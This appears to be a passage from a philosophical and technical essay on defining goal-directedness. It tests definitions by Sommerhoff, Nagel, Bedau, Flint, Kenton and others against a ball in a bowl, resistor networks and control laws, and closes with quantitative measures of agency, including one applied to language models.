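Philosophers and biologists later tried to state this pattern without mentioning minds. Gerd Sommerhoff published his version in 1950 and called it directive correlation. In a penalty kick, for example, the kick determines where the ball goes and, because the goalkeeper sees it, where she dives. If the kick had been different, within limits, the ball's path and the dive would both have changed and would still have matched. The keeper makes a save only if they match. Sommerhoff also required that the two variables could have occurred in any combination. In this case, nothing in physics prevents the keeper from diving left while the ball goes right.

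A ball in the standard bowl meets part of this definition. A shove that moves it 3 m up the side produces a restoring force of 12 N, and a different shove would produce a different force that also returns the ball to the bottom. But the force at 3 m is always 12 N, so not every combination of position and force is possible.

R. B. Braithwaite's definition, from the same period, is simpler. He used the term "variancy" for the set of all circumstances in which a system, starting from a given state, ends up at the goal. The system is plastic if this set has more than one member. The ball is extremely plastic, since it ends up at the bottom after any sequence of shoves and gusts that eventually stops.

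Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence in a 1961 book and again in lectures in 1977. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines persistence as making changes to compensate for a disturbance that would otherwise keep the system from its outcome. Nagel's standard example was the water content of mammalian blood, which stays near 90% because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it at rates that depend on the current level.

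The ball has both properties. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau makes the same point about a marble in a bowl and a damped pendulum. Nagel conceded that without a further condition the label would apply to "well nigh all processes" in which a system returns to equilibrium, and would then be superfluous.

### Nagel's attempt to exclude the marble

Nagel also required the variables to be independent, a condition he took from Sommerhoff. Within limits, the value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls this requirement somewhat obscure and says it is meant to exclude processes that follow from simple physical law, such as a marble rolling to the base of a bowl. Nagel didn't make clear which variables have to be independent, and Bedau works through the possibilities.

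Perhaps the test can use any two variables that govern the system. Bedau grants that the marble and the simple pendulum would then fail, but a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with temperature would pass. He may be conceding too much, because the 1 kg ball can have any velocity at any position, so it also passes if position and velocity count as its governing variables.

Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes the rubber pendulum but still allows a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated as well excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the regulation of water in the blood, because the kidneys and muscles respond separately to the water's concentration and not to each other.

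A more promising reading is that the deflecting variables must be independent of the restoring ones. Andrew Woodfield objected in 1976 that this excludes the systems Nagel wanted to include. In a working regulator, the restoring action matches the deflection, so the two can't be independent.

The ball passes if we call the wind the deflecting variable, but fails if we choose the displacement, because the displacement fixes the restoring force at 4 N per metre. The disturbing and restoring forces on a pendulum are equal and opposite only once it has come to rest, although Bedau treats them as equal and opposite at every moment. When a steady 2 N wind starts to blow on the 1 kg ball at the bottom of its bowl, the restoring force is zero, and at the far end of the first swing it is 2.9 N. At any given moment, a 2 N wind is compatible with any position of the ball, and therefore with any restoring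 force.

Nagel answered Woodfield that the restoring and deflecting variables may depend on each other because of how the system is put together, but not because of the laws of nature alone. His example was the Watt governor, whose spinning arms spread as a steam engine speeds up, closing the engine's steam valve. When the governor isn't connected to the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the match between them comes from how the system is assembled.

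Bedau replies that the same is true of the bowl. If someone shatters it or slices off its sides, the restoring force no longer matches the deflection, so this match also depended on how the system was put together. A defender of Nagel could answer that unhitching a governor leaves it in working order, while shattering the bowl destroys it. Replacing the bowl with a spring of 4 N/m removes this difference. Unhooked from the ball, the spring still works, and any stretch is compatible with any position of the ball. When the spring is hooked up, the ball moves exactly as it did in the bowl. A ball on a spring therefore meets Nagel's amended condition. That condition is weaker than the test of freezing a sensor's reading, which the motor on the flat table passed and the spring failed.

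Nagel's condition also depends on what people know. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, explains that variables count as independent when no known law of nature connects them, and that Nagel accepted this dependence on current knowledge. In 1961 Nagel had already asked whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis. He recalled that, before Newton, people regarded the fall of heavy bodies and the rise of smoke as goal-directed, because they thought each thing sought its natural place. By that standard, the ball in the bowl would clearly have counted as a system with a goal.

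Robert Van Gulick suggested a different condition, that the link between deflection and restoration must not be simple and direct. In reply, Bedau imagines a pendulum that hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The band's temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The link is now very indirect, but this pendulum has no more of a goal than an ordinary one.

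### Whether the missing ingredient is value

Bedau concludes that no condition on a system's dynamics will exclude the marble. He proposes that it lacks a goal because its return to the bottom does nobody any good. If an animal had an organ of balance consisting of a marble-like body in a bowl-like cavity, or a surveyor used a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is steady, the marble would roll as before but would now contribute to the goals of the animal or the surveyor. Bedau offers value as a necessary but not sufficient condition, and adds that somebody's having believed or intended that the system would be of value may be enough to meet this condition.

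This explains why the same bowl can seem purposeful in one setting and not in another. The explanation works less well for systems that benefit nobody. Tugby recalls a case from Rosenblueth and Wiener in which a weapon turns out to be organized so that it kills innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. Its behaviour benefits neither the victims nor the designer, but it tracks its targets as well as any other weapon. People who worry about optimizers usually have such cases in mind, so a definition that excludes these cases would leave out much of what worries them.

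Bedau's approach also needs an account of which things have interests. He holds that a plant has interests and a vortex in a draining bath does not, though both need a supply of water to keep going. He leaves it to a theory of value to explain the difference.

All these arguments start from the premise that the marble has no goal, and a definition is rejected if it gives the marble one. Okasha questions this approach. Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr both assumed that they already knew, apart from a few hard cases, which processes were goal-directed, and that these processes formed a natural kind. Okasha points out that "goal-directed" is neither a technical term nor widely used in biology, and considers the alternative that people project goals onto nature.

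### Goals that a system never reaches

A definition based on reaching the goal has trouble identifying the goal when it isn't reached. Tugby discusses an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse appears. Nothing in the cat's behaviour shows that it is after a mouse rather than a bird. Considering what the cat would do if a mouse came out is the natural repair, but it doesn't single out the mouse as the goal. Scheffler observed that the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it was not waiting for cream.

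Douglas Ehring describes a bird of prey that systematically misjudges its strike, so it wounds its victims but rarely kills them. Both what the bird does and what it would do in other circumstances suggest that its goal is to wound. The ball in a steady wind raises the same problem, even though it has no mind, because its behaviour gives no reason to call the bottom its target and its distance from the bottom an error.

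Woodfield considered adding the proviso that the behaviour would have ended at the goal if no obstacle had been present. Tugby objects that nobody can list all possible obstacles in advance. If we define an obstacle as whatever prevents the outcome, the proviso becomes the trivial claim that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it. He compares this to attempts to define fragility or solubility by what would happen under certain conditions, which have met the same kinds of counterexample. He suggests taking seriously the view that goal-directedness is a real property that explains such hypothetical behaviour and doesn't reduce to it.

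The proviso also undermines James's test. A ball trapped behind a ridge would have reached the bottom without the ridge, and the iron filings would have reached the magnet without the card. To exclude these cases, we have to disqualify a system for being stopped by an obstacle, but to include the unlucky cat, we have to allow some failures. Deciding which obstacles a system ought to overcome requires a judgement about its abilities, which the definitions above don't supply.

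### A ridge in the bowl

Suppose a ridge crosses the right-hand side of the standard bowl, one metre from the bottom, with a shallow pocket behind it. The 1 kg ball needs half a joule to climb from the floor of the pocket to the crest. A ball that rolls in from 3 m out reaches the ridge with about 9 J of kinetic energy and goes over it. A ball placed at rest in the pocket stays there, like the filings under the card.

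The robot Flint adds to the valley would lift the ball over the ridge, but Flint notes that it also makes the system fragile in new ways. Cutting one wire or changing one bit of memory may disable the robot, whereas almost no microscopic change to a system of only a ball and a valley will keep the ball from reaching the bottom.

A passive system can also get round an obstacle. If someone pours a bucket of water behind the ridge instead of placing a ball there, some of it fills the pocket to the crest and the rest flows over to the bottom. A stream also divides round a boulder. Water reaches the low ground by whatever route is open, which fits James's description of a fixed end and varying means. Only the water left in the pocket stays stuck behind the obstacle, as his filings do.

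A single ball can cross the ridge too, if it is small enough for heat to shake it noticeably. Take a plastic bead a thousandth of a millimetre across, in water, in a landscape with two hollows and a ridge between them. The water molecules jostle it constantly, and occasionally a run of lucky kicks carries it over the top. Hendrik Kramers worked out the rate in 1940. With strong friction it is

rate = (√(k₁k₂) / 2πc) exp(−ΔU/k_BT)

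where ΔU is the height of the ridge above the hollow, k₁ is the stiffness at the bottom of the hollow, k₂ measures how sharply the crest curves, and k_BT is the typical energy of thermal motion. The formula holds when the ridge is several times higher than k_BT. For this bead c is about 9.4 × 10⁻⁹ N·s/m. If both k₁ and k₂ are a millionth of a newton per metre, the average waiting times are as follows:

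| Height of ridge (multiples of k_BT) | Average wait before crossing |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9 seconds |
| 10 | 22 minutes |
| 15 | 2 days |
| 20 | 11 months |

The half-joule ridge in front of the 1 kg ball is about 10²⁰ times k_BT high, so heat will never carry that ball across.

The bead also crosses back, but less often if the second hollow is deeper. If the hollows are equally wide and differ in depth by 5k_BT, it spends about 148 times as long in the deeper one. It therefore finds the deeper hollow and mostly stays there, without sensing or planning anything. Simulated annealing, an optimization method that Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi published in 1983, imitates this process. The program sometimes accepts a step that makes its solution worse, with a probability that falls exponentially with the size of the loss, and it gradually lowers the simulated temperature.

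So some passive relaxation passes the obstacle test, but the bead and the robot differ in how much harder crossing becomes as the obstacle grows. Doubling the ridge from 10 to 20k_BT multiplies the bead's waiting time by about 22,000, while doubling the height of a barrier roughly doubles the work for a robot that lifts things over it.

Some animals would also do poorly in this comparison. James's frog explores restlessly until it happens on the rim of the jar. In a passage with ten forks, where every wrong turning leads back to the start, an animal that chooses at random needs about a thousand attempts on average to get through, and each further fork doubles the average. If the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of forks, that is a sign of blind search in a frog or a bead. Slower growth is a sign that the searcher uses information about the obstacle.

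### Changing the target

Flint lists retargetability as one of the ways optimizing systems differ. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target and leave it an optimizing system. In Flint's example, altering a few memory registers in a robot that is moving a vase makes it take the vase somewhere else, and it copes with interference as well as before. Flipping the sign of a few calculations in the valley robot would make it carry the ball to the highest point. No microscopic change to a valley will make a ball settle elsewhere. A tree is in between, since giving it leaves of a different shape would mean changing the genes in all its cells at once.

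Retargetability suggests that the target is stored separately from the machinery that reaches it. Mayr used a related idea to define goal-directed processes. As Okasha explains it, such a process follows an evolved program, mainly a genetic one, that encodes the goal. Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex also follows a program but pursues no goal. Retargetability also requires the system to converge on its new target from many starting points, which the reflex may not do.

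A steady wind gives the ball a new resting point, to which it returns just as robustly, so its target can be changed without moving or reshaping the bowl. If a fan supplies the wind, a small turn of its speed knob is enough to move the target.

We could exclude the fan by keeping the system's original boundary, but the ball differs from the robot wherever we draw it. The wind that retargets the ball is the same kind of influence as a disturbance, so a given force moves the resting point equally far whether somebody intended a new target or the wind arrived by chance. Making the bowl shallower therefore makes the ball easier to retarget and, to the same degree, easier to disturb.

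If a regulated system uses integral action to hold the ball at a mark set by a dial, turning the dial moves the resting point, but a steady wind doesn't. One commenter on Flint's definition noticed that to make a heating system aim for a higher temperature, one has to turn up the dial or tamper with the sensor so that it reads too low. Tampering with the radiator doesn't have this effect, because the thermostat compensates for it.

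A passive system can also have an adjustable target. If a spring holds the ball, moving the far end of the spring by a metre moves the resting point by a metre and leaves the stiffness at 4 N/m. A lever could reduce the hand movement needed to 10 cm, but the hand would then feel ten times the spring's force whenever the ball lagged behind or somebody held it back. Somebody turning an electronic dial feels no force from the ball. In a passive device, a small change can have a large effect on the target only if the person making it also bears the load. Retargeting without bearing that load therefore depends on the same decoupling that distinguished the motor from the spring.

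### A network that minimizes its own heating

Electrical resistors are a harder case. Suppose a source drives 4 A through two resistors side by side, one of 1 ohm and one of 3 ohms. The current divides into 3 A and 1 A, and the resistors together turn 12 W into heat. If each carried 2 A, they would produce 16 W. In general, with a current i in the first resistor, the heating is

i² + 3(4 − i)²

which is smallest at i = 3. Any network of ordinary resistors divides a given supply of current so that the total heating is as small as possible, a result that goes back to the nineteenth century.

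The network reaches this state by relaxation. Real wires store a little charge, so the voltage v across the resistors takes a moment to settle. If C is the capacitance and I is the supplied current,

C v' = −(1/R₁ + 1/R₂) v + I

This is the light ball's equation, with capacitance in place of friction, 1/R₁ + 1/R₂ in place of the bowl's stiffness, and the current in place of the wind. The network is therefore input-to-state stable, with a gain of 0.75 volts per ampere.

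The circuit also gets round obstacles. If someone cuts the 1-ohm branch, all the current flows through the other branch, and in a larger network it spreads over all the remaining routes. The circuit's target is also easy to change. Turning the knob on the source from 4 A to 8 A moves the resting voltage from 3 V to 6 V, and the circuit converges to the new value just as fast as to the old one. Turning the knob takes a tiny amount of energy compared with the amount it redirects.

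This network satisfies Flint's definition, has a quantity that it minimizes, finds alternative routes and has a dial, but few people would call two resistors an optimizer of any strength. One response is that the source accounts for the optimizer-like behavior, since a source that holds its current steady usually contains a regulator. Without the source, the resistors have only one resting state, at zero volts, and a lasting current would keep them from returning to it, just as a lasting wind does in the bowl example.

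Another response is to keep the source inside the system and examine how disturbances affect the network. A stray current of 1 A that leaks in at the top of the resistors raises the voltage by 0.75 V, just as turning the knob up by 1 A would. As with the ball and the fan, nothing in the network makes it follow the knob but resist the leak. Retargetability is therefore weak evidence that a system is an optimizer unless the system also holds its new target against disturbances that don't come through the knob.

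### Reversing the effect of an action

One can also vary the circumstances by changing what a system's actions do. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. To formalize the definition, they add a second layer of variables to a causal diagram, which describe how each ordinary variable responds to its causes. One then changes how the world responds to an action and checks whether the rule that produces the action changes too.

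The bowl fails because its slope doesn't adjust when the effect of a push changes. If the ball has half the mass, a given push accelerates it twice as much, but the slope still pushes with 4 N per metre of displacement. If a linkage reversed the effect of the push, the slope would keep driving the ball outwards.

A thermostat fails as well. Suppose it is set to 20°C, it is 10°C outside, and the heater can warm the room to 15°C above the outside temperature. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler of the same power, the thermostat switches the cooler on when the room drops below 20°C. This makes the room colder, so the thermostat never switches the cooler off, and the room approaches −5°C. A person operating the switch by hand would soon notice that the room was getting colder and leave the cooler off.

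If a device's maker counts as part of the system, the thermostat qualifies as an optimizer, but so does the bowl in Bedau's surveying instrument. The engineer would have wired the thermostat the other way for a cooler, and the instrument's maker would have shaped the bowl differently if marbles rolled uphill.

The test is demanding, but passing it doesn't take much machinery. Roger Nussbaum showed in 1983 how a fixed control law can cope without knowing which way its actions work. For the light ball on a flat table, with c = 1 and a motor that someone may have wired backwards, one such law gives

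x' = b z² cos(z) x

z' = x²

where b is 1 or −1, depending on the wiring, and z starts at zero and accumulates the squared error. The rate of change of x² is 2b z² cos(z) z', which we can integrate:

x² = x(0)² + 2b(z² sin z + 2z cos z − 2 sin z)

If z grew without limit, the bracket would swing between ever larger positive and negative values, and the right side would eventually become negative for either wiring. Since x² can't be negative, z must level off, which requires the error to go to zero. From a start at 1 m, one wiring takes the ball out to 1.4 m before it returns for good. The other brings it in to about 0.25 m, then out to 6.4 m, before it returns for good.

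This rule changes what it does when its actions have the opposite effect, although it has only one memory variable and no description of the world. In still air it handles such reversals better than the thermostat, but in a lasting wind it performs much worse than the bowl. The wind keeps the error from vanishing, so z keeps growing, the motor's force repeatedly changes direction, and each wrong phase throws the ball further out than the last. The ball is therefore not input-to-state stable under this rule. A simple device can adapt to reversed effects without being robust against disturbances, and vice versa.

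The resistor network seems to meet Kenton's informal definition too. If the action is the division of the current and its effect is heat, then replacing the 1-ohm resistor with one of 9 ohms changes the effect. The current in that branch then falls from 3 A to 1 A, which again minimizes the heating. But the resistance determines both how much heat a current produces and how strongly the branch opposes the current. If we change only the consequences, for example by placing the first resistor beside something that heat would damage, the currents stay the same. An agent trying to avoid the damage would send the current through the other branch.

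### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Systems can meet each of these tests to different degrees, so several researchers have proposed measures instead of a dividing line. *Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg, compares two ways of predicting a system's behaviour: a device hypothesis, which specifies an output for every input, and an agent hypothesis, which specifies a goal and predicts whatever would achieve it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent, based on its behaviour and the observer's prior assumptions. The paper illustrates the method with objects moving on a grid.

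A small example in this style shows how the probability that the ball is an agent depends on what counts as a device's input. The ball is on a row of eleven cells with the bottom in the middle, and it moves one cell left or right at each step until it reaches the bottom. Suppose an observer gives agents and devices equal odds at first, treats all eleven possible goals as equally likely, and then sees the ball move towards the middle from every other cell. Only one of the eleven goals fits. If a device's input is the direction of the slope, there are four possible rules, one of which fits, and the probability that the ball is an agent is 27%. If the input is the ball's position, a device needs a separate instruction for each of ten cells, so only one of 1,024 possible sets of instructions fits, and the probability rises to 99%.

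The ridge changes the result. If the ball stops at the ridge when it starts on the right, but in the middle when it starts on the left, no single goal explains both outcomes unless the observer assumes that the ball can't climb the ridge. So this measure includes James's test, but again only with an assumption about what the ball can do.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The goal-based prediction comes from hypothetical goal-seekers that achieve a given amount of utility and otherwise choose as randomly as possible, and the measure uses the one that predicts best. In a single choice between two options, a system that always takes the better one scores 1 bit, and a system that takes it 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits.

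If we treat the ball's steps as choices, it gets the maximum score, 5 bits. From five cells out, the assumption that it seeks the middle predicts all five steps with near certainty, while random choice would produce them one time in 32. But if we treat the steps as the physics of the bowl, the ball makes no choices and there is nothing to score. The score also depends on which goals the observer allows. A ridge that traps the ball lowers its score for reaching the middle, but a short-sighted preference for low ground still predicts its steps perfectly. A wide enough range of goals will contain one that fits almost any regular behaviour, just as inverse optimality gives a cost function for which friction is optimal.

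*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures goal-directedness separately from ability. It estimates each model's capabilities from its performance on subtasks, then measures how fully the model uses them on a larger task. Most of the models did not use them fully. This measure treats failure more fairly than plasticity does, because a system that lacks the ability to get round an obstacle isn't marked down for being stopped by it. For the same reason, it would give the trapped ball a generous score. Rolling downhill is all the ball can do, and it does that completely, so its lack of other abilities would lower its score only if the measure required some minimum of them. The ball also can't be given a task, so the measure still depends on retargetability.

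David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that every measurement of agency involves such choices, because agency can be measured only relative to a frame of reference, which includes where the system's boundary lies and what counts as its goal. For the ball on eleven cells, simply describing its input as a position instead of a slope raised the probability of agency from 27% to 99%.
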